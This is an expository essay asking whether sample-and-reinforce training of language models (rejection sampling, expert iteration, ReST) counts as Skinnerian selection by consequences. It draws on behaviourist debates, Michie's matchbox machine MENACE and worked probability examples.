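# Sample-and-reinforce training of language models as literal selection by consequences

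## How language models learn from their own samples, and what Skinner meant by selection

A large language model is a program that produces text. Most of its training consists of predicting text that people wrote. In a further stage, the model generates several responses to a question, a checker scores them, and training uses the scores to determine which responses become more probable. The term "sample-and-reinforce training" covers every method of this kind, including rejection-sampling fine-tuning, expert iteration, self-taught reasoning and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Developers use these methods mainly for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result.

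The psychologist B. F. Skinner described learning in similar terms. An animal behaves in various ways, and some of these become more common because of their consequences. Skinner called this selection by consequences and grouped it with Darwin's natural selection. Whether sample-and-reinforce training also belongs in that group depends on what the training does to a model and on exactly what Skinner claimed.

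### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rare one, a digit, or a comma. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them.

Pretraining changes them with the help of a very large body of existing text. At each position the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next, and from these probabilities it computes the next-token loss:

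L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the weights and xₜ for the token at position t. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.25, that token adds −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, to the loss; at 0.5 it adds only about 0.69. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Many such steps produce a base model. Next-token training is this procedure applied to any given text, such as a web page or a worked solution that a mathematician wrote for training.

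The training text alone determines the target. If a document continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the update raises the probability of "Paris", whether the model would have produced "Paris" or "Lyon". The update does not require the model to generate any text.

### Sampling responses and scoring them

To obtain a response, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt, runs the model again on the longer sequence, and continues until the model produces an end marker. A model used in this way is a policy, a rule that gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability. That probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

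π_θ(y | x) = Πₜ p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Because sampling is random, the same prompt can produce responses that differ in a word, in the method of solution or in the answer. Samples are on-policy when they come from the current model rather than from an older version or another model.

On a hard problem, the response usually contains a chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps written before the final answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so an early step can change the answer. A chain of thought can also contain a check of the result, or an abandoned attempt followed by a fresh start. Much of the interest in sample-and-reinforce training comes from the way such passages become more common during training.

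The checker is often a verifier, a program that scores a response, in the simplest case 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. In mathematics it typically extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored one, and in programming it runs the code against tests. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives a 1 to bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number and a 0 to sound reasoning with a slip in the last line.

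In one round of sample-and-reinforce training, the program samples a batch of responses from the current policy, the verifier scores them, and an update to the weights makes the high-scoring responses more probable. The updated model usually produces the next batch. Training pushes up the expected score J(θ), exactly in some methods and roughly in others. J(θ) is the average of the verifier's scores over the responses that the policy would produce. The methods differ mainly in how they turn scores into weight changes. Some discard the failures and apply next-token training to the rest, while others weight each response by how well it did. None of them requires a person to write out a solution.

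### From the law of effect to the operant

The psychologist Edward Thorndike stated the underlying idea in 1911 and called it the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, so they are more likely to recur when it does. Those followed by discomfort become less likely to recur. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. Sutton and Barto quote Thorndike at length in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, first published in 1998.

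Sutton and Barto describe the law of effect as both selectional and associative. It is selectional because it involves trying alternatives and choosing among them by their consequences, and associative because it ties the chosen alternatives to particular situations. Natural selection has only the first property, and supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the right answer for each case, has only the second. Their book predates today's language models, but next-token training closely fits its description of supervised learning, with the next token of the document serving as the teacher's answer.

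In a passage from *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society* that the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces, Skinner acknowledged that Thorndike's law had stated the process "fairly explicitly". The Foundation's *A brief survey of operant behavior* (2014) describes his standard demonstration, which uses a hungry rat in a box. For several days a dispenser drops bits of food into a tray, until the rat goes to the tray when it hears the dispenser. The experimenter then raises a lever slightly, so that the rat's touch moves it and the movement sets off the dispenser. The rat touches the lever, eats, and at once begins to press it fairly rapidly.

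In Skinner's example, a rat touches a lever, food arrives, and pressing becomes frequent. Skinner insisted that this "is not trial-and-error learning", whereas Sutton and Barto use that phrase for the law of effect. The disagreement is largely about wording. No string of failures comes before the rat's success, but Sutton and Barto's definition doesn't require one. It requires only that good or bad outcomes change the tendency to select an action again, as the food does for the rat.

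Skinner's more distinctive contribution was the view that reinforcement makes a class of responses more frequent. The particular press that the food followed cannot become more frequent, because it is over. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's excerpt from *Science and Human Behavior*, he argues that one can predict only that similar responses will occur, so the unit of a predictive science is "not a response but a class of responses". He called such a class an operant, because the behaviour operates on the environment and produces consequences.

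An operant is a class of responses defined by their effects rather than their movements. In *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, Skinner (1969) gives the case of a person who flips a light switch and thereby also alerts a prowler. The person makes one movement, but lighting the room and alerting the prowler are different consequences, and each helps define a different operant. Different movements can also belong to the same operant, as when reinforcing one lever press makes presses of quite different form more probable. The contingency, which is the dependence of the consequence on some property of the behaviour, defines the operant. Skinner cautioned that the members of an operant are not completely interchangeable, and that identifying which property of a response the reinforcement depended on requires a survey of many instances.

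The need to define responses as classes is even clearer for language models than for rats. A chain of thought of several hundred tokens will hardly ever recur word for word, so a response that becomes "more frequent" after training must be a response type, a class of sampled responses that share a feature. The probability of a response type is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses in it. Researchers estimate this sum by drawing samples and counting those that belong to the class. Skinner similarly counted instances of an animal's behavior and inferred a probability from their frequency.

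### Selection by consequences as a kind of cause

In 1953 Skinner wrote that operant reinforcement resembles natural selection "in certain respects", with novel forms of behaviour taking the place of mutations. Skinner (1981) went further in *Selection by Consequences*, published in *Science*, and counted operant conditioning as one of three kinds of selection. Natural selection acts on species, operant conditioning acts on the behaviour of an individual, and the third kind acts on the practices of a culture, through their effect on the success of the group. Only operant conditioning runs fast enough for an observer to follow from moment to moment, so Skinner called it "selection in progress".

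Skinner also names two things that had to evolve before operant conditioning could work. One is a susceptibility to reinforcement by certain consequences, such as food. The other is a supply of behaviour with no fixed tie to particular stimuli, from which consequences can select. His example for speech is the babbling of infants. Sample-and-reinforce training has an obvious candidate for each. The update rule makes the model susceptible to the verifier's score, and random sampling from the base model supplies the behaviour. Skinner did not draw this parallel, and whether these ingredients are enough depends on the criteria for selection in general.

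The summary of Skinner's article calls selection by consequences a causal mode "found only in living things, or in machines made by living things". Taken alone, that phrase would include language models. The body of the article is more guarded. There Skinner writes that a computer can "model" natural selection or operant conditioning if a living thing has built and programmed it, but a program can model a process without undergoing it. The article therefore leaves room for the view that a machine can be a genuine case of selection by consequences, but Skinner gives no argument for that view, and the word "model" counts slightly against it.

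Later behaviourists did build such programs. In *A computational model of selection by consequences*, McDowell (2004) simulated an organism whose repertoire of behaviours underwent selection, reproduction and mutation over many generations. McDowell reinforced the organism's behaviour on random-interval schedules, under which a reward becomes available after unpredictable waits. McDowell deliberately modelled the program on Darwinian selection, whereas the engineers who built sample-and-reinforce training were trying to raise scores, even if their procedure turns out to be selection too.

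### Evaluative and instructive feedback

Sutton and Barto's distinction between evaluative and instructive feedback lets us compare the two kinds of training more precisely. Evaluative feedback grades the action the learner took, while instructive feedback specifies the action it should have taken. Suppose the learner picks action 32 out of 100. Evaluative feedback might be a score of 7.2, whereas instructive feedback would identify action 67 as the correct one.

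The instruction carries far more information than the score. A learner can act on an instruction at once, but a score of 7.2 is of little use until the learner has tried other actions and seen what they earn. A learner given only evaluative feedback must therefore search among actions, which Sutton and Barto call learning by selection, in contrast to learning by instruction. They also observe that instruction is typically the same whatever the learner did, so it is "not really feedback at all". Next-token training has this feature, as the Paris example showed. A verifier's score, by contrast, depends on which response the model produced.

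The distinction still holds when the score can only be 1 or 0, as with most verifiers, because a single success or failure doesn't show whether the action was the right one. Sutton and Barto demonstrate this with a choice between two actions that each succeed only some of the time. Their "supervised" learner counts every success as proof that the chosen action was correct and every failure as proof that the other one was, then picks the action it has counted as correct more often. When the two actions succeed with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, both fail so often that the learner keeps switching between them. When the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, it easily gets stuck on the worse one. In 2,000 simulated runs of each task, it learned to choose the better action only slightly more than half the time.

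An older rule from the theory of learning automata, linear reward-inaction, changes nothing after a failure. After a success it moves the probability of the chosen action a fixed fraction α of the way towards 1:

π(a) ← π(a) + α [1 − π(a)]

This rule eventually did very well on the task with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, but not on the one with 0.8 and 0.9, and it was slow on both. It is distantly related to the language-model methods that keep the accepted samples and discard the rest. A failure is less informative with a language model than in a choice between two actions, where the failure of one is at least some evidence for the other. A wrong proof leaves an astronomical number of alternatives, nearly all of them also wrong.

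Skinner drew a related distinction between a poker player whose play has been shaped by long exposure to the game and one who consults a table of odds. The two may make the same moves, but he held that "the controlling variables are different", and that the behaviours are therefore different too. Similarly, one model might learn to check its sums by predicting textbooks in which people check theirs, and another because checked answers scored well. Both might write the same lines, but on Skinner's view their behaviour would still need different explanations. The parallel is loose, since predicting a text is not the same as following a rule, but it shows why the histories of two behaviours can matter even when the behaviours look the same.

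### One prompt and three types of response

In an invented example, the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the base model gives three types of response.

| Type | What the response contains | Probability | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adds 340 and 68 and answers 408 | 0.10 | 1 |
| B | Does the same, then divides 408 by 24 to confirm that the result is 17 | 0.02 | 1 |
| C | Makes a slip and gives a wrong answer | 0.88 | 0 |

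These probabilities are illustrative, and any current model would do better on this sum. The expected score is 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12. A hundred samples would contain about ten responses of type A and two of type B. A batch of eight would contain at least one B with probability 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 0.15, and only wrong answers with probability 0.88⁸, or about 0.36. If all eight answers are wrong, every score is zero and there is no success to reinforce. Skinner wrote that "Selection must wait upon variation" in an essay excerpted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 52* (2024). Likewise, training cannot reinforce a type B response until the model samples one.

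Next-token training on a written solution of type B would raise the probability of that text from the first update, however rarely the model produced anything like it.

The word "operant" is also hard to apply to this example. The verifier checks only the final answer, so the contingency is the same for A and B. By Skinner's definition they are two forms of a single operant, "answering 408". When a B response scores 1, the score doesn't show whether the self-check contributed anything. Self-checking would count as a separate unit of behaviour only if its instances rose and fell together under some common influence. Skinner applied this test to "proximity seeking" when other psychologists proposed it as a unit. Whether self-checking passes in a given model has to be determined by experiment.

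One question is whether sampling, scoring and updating are literally a case of selection by consequences, and a closer one than next-token training, or only resemble one. The comparison is common. Harvard's *Pivotal role of reinforcement learning in modern large language models*, a short explainer, begins with the rat in Skinner's box and describes "an important thread" that connects his work with present-day AI. But two processes can be historically connected and still work quite differently.

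The other question is what the description would explain if it were literal. Skinner wanted selection to replace explanations by purpose. He wrote that the consequences of an operant merely resemble the consequences that shaped it, and are not what the behaviour is now for. For type B, this would mean that a trained model checks its arithmetic because responses containing checks scored well in the past, and we would not need to assume a wish to be right. But A and B earn the same score, and the model was already producing B before the verifier scored anything. To explain checking by selection, one would have to show why it should become more common relative to plain correct answers, and would still need to explain where the first checks came from.

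## What a learning process needs in order to count as selection

To judge whether a learning process is literally selection, we need a definition that a process could fail to meet. It has to be broader than natural selection, which requires offspring and so would exclude all learning, but narrower than improvement through trial, which would include almost all of it. Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001) looked for such a definition in *A general account of selection*. Hull was a philosopher, Langman an immunologist and Glenn a behaviour analyst, and they wanted one account to cover evolution by genes, the immune system's reaction to foreign molecules (antigens), and operant learning.

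### A definition for genes, antibodies and behaviour

One account of selection has three elements. Replication makes copies that pass structure on. Variation is the differences that arise among the copies. Environmental interaction is the encounter with the surroundings in which some variants do better than others. Selection occurs when replication and interaction alternate in repeated cycles, and some variants leave more copies than others because of how they fared in the interaction.

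A dark coat may hide a mouse from predators, and the genes for dark coats then leave more copies. In the immune system, a white blood cell multiplies when its receptor happens to fit an antigen. We can identify and count the copies in both cases. In operant learning, a rat presses a lever more often after pressing brings food, but nothing in the rat obviously corresponds to a copy of a press. Hull and colleagues describe the effects of an animal's interaction with its environment as changes in its nervous system, so any replication would have to happen there.

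Hull and colleagues also acknowledge that organisms play different parts in the three processes. In evolution, organisms do most of the interacting. In immunity, the organism is the container in which antibodies meet antigens. Operant behaviour mostly involves the world outside the organism, and its results, like those of the immune system, do not pass to later organisms. All three processes involve repetition and a great deal of waste, and Hull and colleagues regard the waste as the main reason such processes can generate anything new.

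Langman's two coauthors returned to the subject after his death. They considered genes and antibodies relatively unproblematic examples, but conceded that operant learning and cultural evolution raised more serious difficulties. In *Learning and selection* (2008), the philosopher Justine Kingsbury applied a slightly modified version of the definition and concluded that some learning processes satisfy it and many do not. Her conclusion suggests testing each learning process separately.

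### Whether reinforcement and natural selection share a causal structure

Some psychologists reject even the limited claim about operant learning. They argue that two processes belong to the same kind only if they share a causal structure. Natural selection works through births and deaths in a population, whereas reinforcement works through entirely different mechanisms in a single animal. They therefore consider the resemblance superficial and don't expect it to yield a detailed understanding of behaviour.

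The argument is weakest where it infers different causal structures from different mechanisms. In *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process*, Baum points out that Darwin had a theory of evolution without knowing modern genetics. Darwin needed to know only that the traits of one generation tend to reappear in the next. Baum calls this recurrence and treats copying as one form of it. In his account, every evolutionary process consists of variation, recurrence and selection, and selection is recurrence at rates that differ because variants have different effects on the environment. In operant behaviour, a response recurs because situations evoke it again, without a copying mechanism.

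The objectors have a stronger case about detail. Calling learning "selection" doesn't let a psychologist predict how fast a rat will learn, or how long it will keep pressing a lever once the food stops. Those predictions require the learning rule, much as a biologist needs genetics to predict how a trait passes to offspring. So the description could be literally true even if most of the explanation has to come from the mechanism.

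In Baum's account, the competing variants are different ways of doing the same job, and each occurrence of one takes the place of another. An animal might catch termites with its fingers, a leaf, a stick or a leaf stem, and each method makes up some share of its attempts over a given period. Selection is a change in these shares. Baum defines the variants by their effects, as Skinner defined operants, but he also allows for competition among methods that accomplish the same thing with varying success.

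In *The non-existent link between the logic of reflex and the ideology of natural selection*, Ribes-Iñesta (2018) argues that such competition is impossible because selection requires at least two alternatives and an animal cannot perform two different responses at the same moment. Baum's shares avoid this problem because they are measured over a period long enough to contain many responses. Two methods can compete without occurring in the same second, just as two genes can compete without being in the same mouse. This account applies more easily to a language model than to a rat, since the model's policy sets the shares before any response occurs.

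Ribes-Iñesta also raises a logical objection. In Skinner's early work, an operant is a correlation between a class of responses and a class of reinforcing stimuli. If food is part of what makes pressing an operant, then food cannot also be an outside cause that selects the operant. This is a fair complaint about some of Skinner's wording, but identifying the responses separately from the reinforcer answers it. If a press is defined as whatever closes the switch under the lever, an experimenter can count presses even when the dispenser is empty. The claim that food made pressing more frequent then relates two independently observable things.

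Ribes-Iñesta also cites experimental evidence, which is harder to set aside. In some experiments, rewarding long pauses between responses made pauses shorter than the rewarded ones more frequent. In others, rats rewarded for pressing with a certain effort or for a certain time pressed below the required level. Ribes-Iñesta concludes that reinforcement may not act selectively at all. A more modest reading is that a reward acts on several classes of response at once. Food that follows a long pause and a press can make pressing in general more frequent, which shortens the pauses between presses. The experiments therefore don't rule out selection, but they show that the rewarded class need not be the one that grows, so one has to count the responses in each class to find out which did.

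### A selectionist who changed his mind

In *Selection by consequences, causality and essentialism*, Burgos (2018) writes as a former defender of "selection by reinforcement", which extended Skinner's idea to Pavlovian conditioning, the kind in which a dog comes to salivate at a signal for food. He pursued this view for about a decade and gave it up when he realised that it had the same flaws as Skinner's version. He had also worked with John Donahoe and David Palmer on a neural-network model of conditioning, published in 1993, which they first presented in selectionist terms. He still works on the model but has concluded that it never needed those terms.

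That a model runs without the word "selection" is only weak evidence against the description, though. A simulation of the genes of a mouse population could list every birth and death without using the word, and it would still contain selection if coat colour affected which mice survived. Donahoe considers the same kind of learning as Burgos and reaches the opposite conclusion. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* (Wasserman, 2025) quotes Donahoe as writing that selection by reinforcement turns an individual's contingencies into "the appearance of intention". Running the model cannot settle their disagreement, which is about what the selectionist description adds to the mechanism.

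Burgos has a stronger point about Pavlovian conditioning. Skinner's account covers only behaviour that has consequences, whereas much evidence indicates that operant and Pavlovian conditioning interact. If a rat's behaviour near the lever comes partly from the smell of food and partly from the results of pressing, then selection by consequences explains at most part of it. Selection can still be a real cause of that behaviour, just as biologists accept that natural selection occurs even though mutation, migration and drift also contribute to evolution.

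A process produced by natural selection can itself be a form of selection. The immune system, for example, evolved by natural selection and selects among antibodies. This counts against an argument that *Behavioral selection in structured populations* attributes to Burgos, that comparing learning to natural selection is misleading because natural selection produced the mechanisms of learning. Simon and Hessen, in *Selection as a Domain-general Evolutionary Process*, view learning as a result of both natural selection and a separate evolutionary process that generates and refines behaviour.

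Burgos also complains that no defender of selection by consequences has said exactly what its "causal mode" is, or why ordinary mechanics could not supply it. Skinner claimed that selection replaces the causes of classical mechanics. Burgos replies that mechanical explanations can be probabilistic, and that the philosopher Elliott Sober has described natural selection as a force that pushes gene frequencies in a direction. This seems right, so a learner can undergo selection even if someone can write an equation for every step, as long as the steps have the right structure.

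### Whether reward strengthens a response or informs the learner

The psychologist William Estes questioned the law of effect, proposing that reward may give the learner information instead of strengthening the response before it. On this view, a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food, and it presses the lever when it wants food.

The two accounts lead to different predictions if the food loses its value. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for a certain food, and the food later makes it ill away from the lever. If training only strengthened pressing, the rat should press as before when it returns to the lever, because no press has yet had a bad result. If the rat learned what pressing brings, it should press less from the start. Anthony Dickinson and others ran such experiments with rats from the early 1980s and found an immediate drop in pressing, although long training could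 weaken or remove this effect.

One selectionist reply is to drop the idea of strengthening. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* describes reinforcement through covariance, the tendency of two quantities to rise and fall together. When the time an animal gives to a behaviour covaries with food or another event that predicts its fitness, the animal gives more time to that behaviour later. The article regards "strength" and "reinforcer" as superfluous. The simplest equation of this type comes from population genetics, where it is the selection term of the Price equation:

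Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

In genetics, z is a trait, w is the number of offspring, and the bars stand for averages. In an invented behavioural example, z is the share of an interval that a rat spends pressing, and w is the weight that the interval has in determining what the rat does next. Over four intervals the rat presses for 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the time and receives 1, 2, 3 and 4 pellets. Weighting the intervals by pellets raises the average from 25 to 30 per cent. If the rat receives the same number of pellets in every interval, the covariance is zero and the average stays at 25 per cent. The calculation has no term for strength and does not specify how a rat could carry out the weighting.

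*Why Do Individuals Seek Information?* gives a formal argument connecting the covariance account of behavioural selection with prediction. It describes a learner that adapts by predicting the consequences of its own actions and acts as if to reduce its average surprise at the results. If the argument holds, informing and selecting are two descriptions of the same process, at least for some learners.

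Even so, the food experiments limit what selection can explain. When the rat presses less before any press has turned out badly, past consequences of pressing cannot account for the change, and the rat has used something it learned elsewhere. It may have undergone selection during training and also have another way of deciding what to do. To show that selection changed behaviour, one must show that the results of earlier responses changed the tendency to respond, and that the learner did not simply work out a better response from other knowledge.

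### Five tests and two contested ones

Any case of selection by consequences should pass five tests, which come from the definition and the dispute about it. Supporters of the idea disagree about two more tests.

| Test | What has to be true | A process that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Own variants | The learner itself produces the alternatives | A pupil memorises an answer key |
| Dependence | The consequence depends on what the learner produced | Food arrives every minute, whatever the rat does |
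| Evaluative feedback | The consequence grades the response without specifying a better one | A coach moves a player's arm into the right position |
| Retention | Variants become more or less common because of their consequences | One variant becomes more common by chance |
| Repetition | Each cycle starts from the results of the one before | An employer chooses once among ten applicants |
| Copying (contested) | A successful variant gives rise to further variants like it | A sculptor reworks a single lump of clay |
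| Blind variation (contested) | Knowledge of what will succeed does not guide the production of variants | A navigator corrects the course by the measured error |

The learner must produce its own variants because these are what the environment selects among. If someone else supplies the successful response, the environment has no behaviour by the learner to act on. The learner doesn't have to invent each variant from nothing, and Skinner didn't suppose that it did. It only has to produce the behaviour that the consequence follows.

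The clause that interaction *makes* replication differential requires both dependence and retention, and either can occur without the other. A consequence may depend on a response without changing what the learner does later, as when a rat presses a lever, eats and learns nothing. A response may also become more common for reasons unrelated to its consequences. Biologists separate selection from genetic drift in the same way, since drift changes gene frequencies through accidents of birth and death. Testing for dependence and retention does not identify which property of a successful variant produced its success. Sober's distinction between "selection of" and "selection for" concerns that question.

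The definition by Hull and colleagues lacks the evaluative test, and the history of immunology shows why it should be added. In 1940 the chemist Linus Pauling proposed that an antigen acts as a template around which an antibody folds into a matching shape. In 1957 the immunologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet proposed that the body already has cells with many different receptors, and that an antigen makes the cells that fit it multiply. Both theories explain why antibodies match antigens, but only Burnet's, which immunologists came to accept, is a theory of selection. Pauling's is a theory of instruction, because the environment imposes the right shape. An account that ignored this difference would count any process that ends in a good fit as selection, including a lesson from a teacher.

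A learning process must repeat to count as selection. An employer who picks the best of ten applicants has selected someone in the everyday sense, but that choice doesn't affect the next ten applicants. In evolution and operant learning, each cycle starts with what survived the last, so small advantages can accumulate.

Authorities disagree most sharply about whether selection requires copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* gives the standard meaning of "replicator" as any entity of which copies are made, and Hull and colleagues make replication part of selection itself. Heschl (2001), in *Natural selection and metaphors of "selection"*, is stricter, holding that true selection always means that living organisms propagate or disappear and that operant learning is only a reorganisation within one organism. This rule would also exclude antibodies,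 although the cells that make them multiply and die at different rates. Baum requires only that variants recur. His position seems better for behaviour, since Skinner's operant was already a class of responses rather than a single response. But someone who starts from Hull's definition can reasonably require copying too, so copying is worth keeping as a separate test.

The requirement of blind variation comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who described creative thought in 1960 as blind variation and selective retention. Blind variation can be systematic. A thief who tries every combination of a lock in numerical order is searching blindly, because the order has no connection with the correct number. Campbell required that the variants be independent of the conditions in which they occur, that a correct trial be no more likely than an incorrect one, and that a new trial not use the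 direction of the last error as a correction. He knew that people often do better than blind search, but he held that their shortcuts contain knowledge produced by earlier rounds of blind variation and selection.

That last move saves the theory but weakens it, because one can always push the blind stage further into the past. Plant breeding also gives a good reason not to require blindness at all. A breeder who crosses two promising varieties guides the variation but still selects when keeping the best of the offspring. Guidance reduces how much selection has to accomplish, and one can measure that reduction while still counting the process as selection.

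### A learning machine made of matchboxes

In 1961 the British researcher Donald Michie devised a machine that learned to play noughts and crosses. He built it from about 300 matchboxes and called it MENACE, for Machine Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine. Each box showed a position that could arise on the machine's turn, and positions that were rotations or reflections of one another shared a box. Each box held coloured beads, and each colour stood for a square the machine could play.

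To make a move, the operator found the box for the current position, shook it, and let one bead roll to the front. The colour of that bead decided the move. After the game, the operator went back to every box the machine had used. If the machine had won, the operator returned the drawn bead to each box and added three more of the same colour. If it had drawn, the operator returned the bead and added one more. If it had lost, the operator took the bead away. Boxes for early positions started with more beads than those for late ones, so that a few losses would not empty them.

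If a box contains four green, four red and four white beads, the chance of drawing green is 4 in 12, or about 0.33. If green comes up and the machine wins, the box then contains seven green beads out of fifteen, and the chance rises to about 0.47. If green comes up and the machine loses, the box contains three green beads out of eleven, and the chance falls to about 0.27.

One can also work out what happens on average. Let pᵢ be the share of colour i in a box with N beads, and let cᵢ be the average number of beads that the box gains or loses when colour i comes up. Colour i comes up with probability pᵢ, so its expected gain per use of the box is pᵢcᵢ. The expected gain of the whole box is the average of all the cᵢ, weighted by their shares, which we can call c̄. If N is large compared with the beads added or removed, the expected change in the share is approximately

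Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ(cᵢ − c̄) / N

This has the form of the replicator equation, which biologists use for variants that reproduce at different rates. A move gains share when it does better than the average of the moves in its box. A move that always leads to a draw gains one bead every time it is played, but it still loses share if the other moves win often enough. Each result also changes the shares less as the box fills, because three new beads make less difference among a hundred than among twelve.

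MENACE fairly clearly passes the five tests. Its own beads determine its moves, and the result of a game depends on those moves, though also on the opponent. The result is evaluative, since a loss doesn't show which move was bad or which would have been better. The operator removes a bead for every move in a lost game, including any good ones. Over many games a good move still tends to gain beads, because it occurs in more wins. Changing the beads changes the chance of the same move the next time the same position arises, and each new game starts with the boxes as the last one left them.

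The machine also passes the copying test, in a physical sense. The operator adds three green beads because the bead that came up was green, and any of the three may come up in a later game and lead to more green beads. The operator has to do the copying, but DNA also relies on enzymes in the cell to copy it. In Hull's terms, the beads are replicators, and the moves they produce interact with the environment.

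MENACE also satisfies Campbell's condition at the start, when every available square has the same number of beads, so the draw doesn't favour good moves. Later draws favour moves that have worked before, but Campbell's account permits this because the preference came entirely from earlier blind draws and their results. MENACE never computes a correction from an error, and it never acquires a new kind of move. If the last red bead leaves a box, red cannot return to it, so the machine can only choose among the moves Michie put there at the beginning.

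Michie's MENACE is a small, artificial case of selection. Each matchbox contains a population of beads, whose proportions change because of what earlier beads brought about. One might object that MENACE only models selection, as Skinner thought a suitably programmed computer could, but its beads and their changing proportions are real, unlike the rain in a simulated storm. A neural network is a harder case because its weights store many behaviours together, so we can't count them as we can count beads.

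MENACE's training would no longer count as selection if, after each game, an expert ignored the result and added three beads for the best move in each position. The machine would probably improve much faster. Beads would still multiply over repeated cycles, but the machine's own moves and their consequences would no longer determine which beads were added.

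## Rejection sampling, expert iteration and self-taught reasoning

The simplest sample-and-reinforce methods resemble MENACE. A program samples responses, discards those that the verifier rejects, and applies next-token training to the rest. A researcher can count the accepted responses in a file, much as Michie's operator could count beads. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), ReST, ReST-EM, expert iteration and the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) all follow versions of this procedure. They differ in whether they run a second round, which model they retrain, and what they do with duplicates and failures. Some of these choices determine whether a procedure counts as selection.

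The original experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and used models far weaker than today's, so their scores are useful here only for comparing versions of a procedure.

### Filtering as conditioning on success

Suppose that a program could draw unlimited samples and that the model could fit the accepted ones perfectly. The new policy would then be the old policy conditioned on success, meaning that each response would have the probability it had among accepted responses:

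π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x) · r(x, y) / r̄(x)

Here r(x, y) is the verifier's score for response y to prompt x, and r̄(x) is the old policy's average score on that prompt. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, derive the same rule from expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between weighting each sampled response by its score and training the model to match the weighted samples.

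For the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", the base model gave type A (correct) a probability of 0.10, type B (correct, with a check) 0.02 and type C (wrong) 0.88, so the average score was 0.12. After one round of exact filtering, A has probability 0.10 / 0.12, or 0.833, B has 0.02 / 0.12, or 0.167, and C has 0. Subtracting the old probability p from the new one gives the change:

Δp = p (r − r̄) / r̄

This is the replicator form that MENACE's beads followed approximately.

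A and B both grow by a factor of about 8.3, so the ratio between them stays at 5 to 1. The training favoured answering 408, but a researcher who counted only self-checks would see them rise from 2 to nearly 17 per cent of responses and might conclude that it had favoured checking. A second round changes nothing, because every remaining response scores 1 and the average is also 1. On a single prompt with a consistent verifier, exact filtering therefore has its full effect in one round.

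Real programs draw a limited number of samples, so chance affects the result. A hundred samples from the base model contain no B with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. In the second round the filter accepts everything, so any change in B's share is due to chance. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that a simple word-frequency model repeatedly refitted to its own unfiltered output undergoes Wright–Fisher drift, the standard mathematical model of genetic drift. The expected share of each word stays the same, but a rare word that appears in none of a round's samples is permanently lost. If the second round on our prompt used twelve samples, B would be missing with probability (5/6)¹², or about 0.11.

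Riis's distinction still applies here, although Riis writes about public text that models increasingly produce, and a neural network would rarely give B a probability of exactly zero, since it also learns from other prompts. The first round passes the retention test because their scores made A and B more common. Further rounds on a prompt that the model always answers correctly can produce only drift.

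### One round or several

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, applied RFT to GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with human-written solutions. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the human-written solutions.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training question from the fine-tuned model.
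3. Discard every solution with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation.
4. Where several solutions use the same equations in the same order, keep one of them.
5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on the human-written solutions together with the accepted ones.

The procedure then stops, so it fails the repetition test. The last step also mixes the model's own successes with human-written solutions, which are plain instruction.

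For LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta, accuracy on new questions rose from 35.9 per cent after the first step to 41.7 per cent after the last. The 33B version did not improve. One possible reason is that it already produced an average of 88.7 correct solutions per hundred samples. By the filtering formula, on a question with that success rate, filtering multiplies the probability of a correct response by only 1.13, compared with 1.88 at the 7B model's average of 53.3. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to a lack of variety in the larger model's correct solutions, which contained only 2.78 distinct lists of equations per question, against 5.25 for the smaller model.

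Removing duplicates also changes which variants spread. A hundred samples for our multiplication prompt contain about ten As and two Bs. If all the As use the same equations, and both Bs add the same division, step 4 leaves one of each, and the ratio of As to Bs falls from 5:1 to 1:1. The verifier still scores both variants the same, but removing duplicates favours the rarer one, which biologists would call negative frequency-dependent selection. Self-checks could therefore spread under RFT without making the model more accurate. Yuan and colleagues found similar accuracy with and without duplicates, though removing them worked better for three of the four models and made training much faster.

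ReST (Reinforced Self-Training) adds repetition. In its "Grow" step, as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes it, the policy generates several outputs for each prompt. In its "Improve" step, a reward model trained to predict preferences scores the outputs, and the program fine-tunes the policy on those above a threshold. It then repeats the process with a higher threshold. Graded scores can separate responses that a simple verifier treats alike. If response A scored 0.6 and response B scored 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 would keep both, and a threshold of 0.7 would keep only B. Singh and colleagues point out that when scores are only 0 or 1, every threshold in between selects the same responses.

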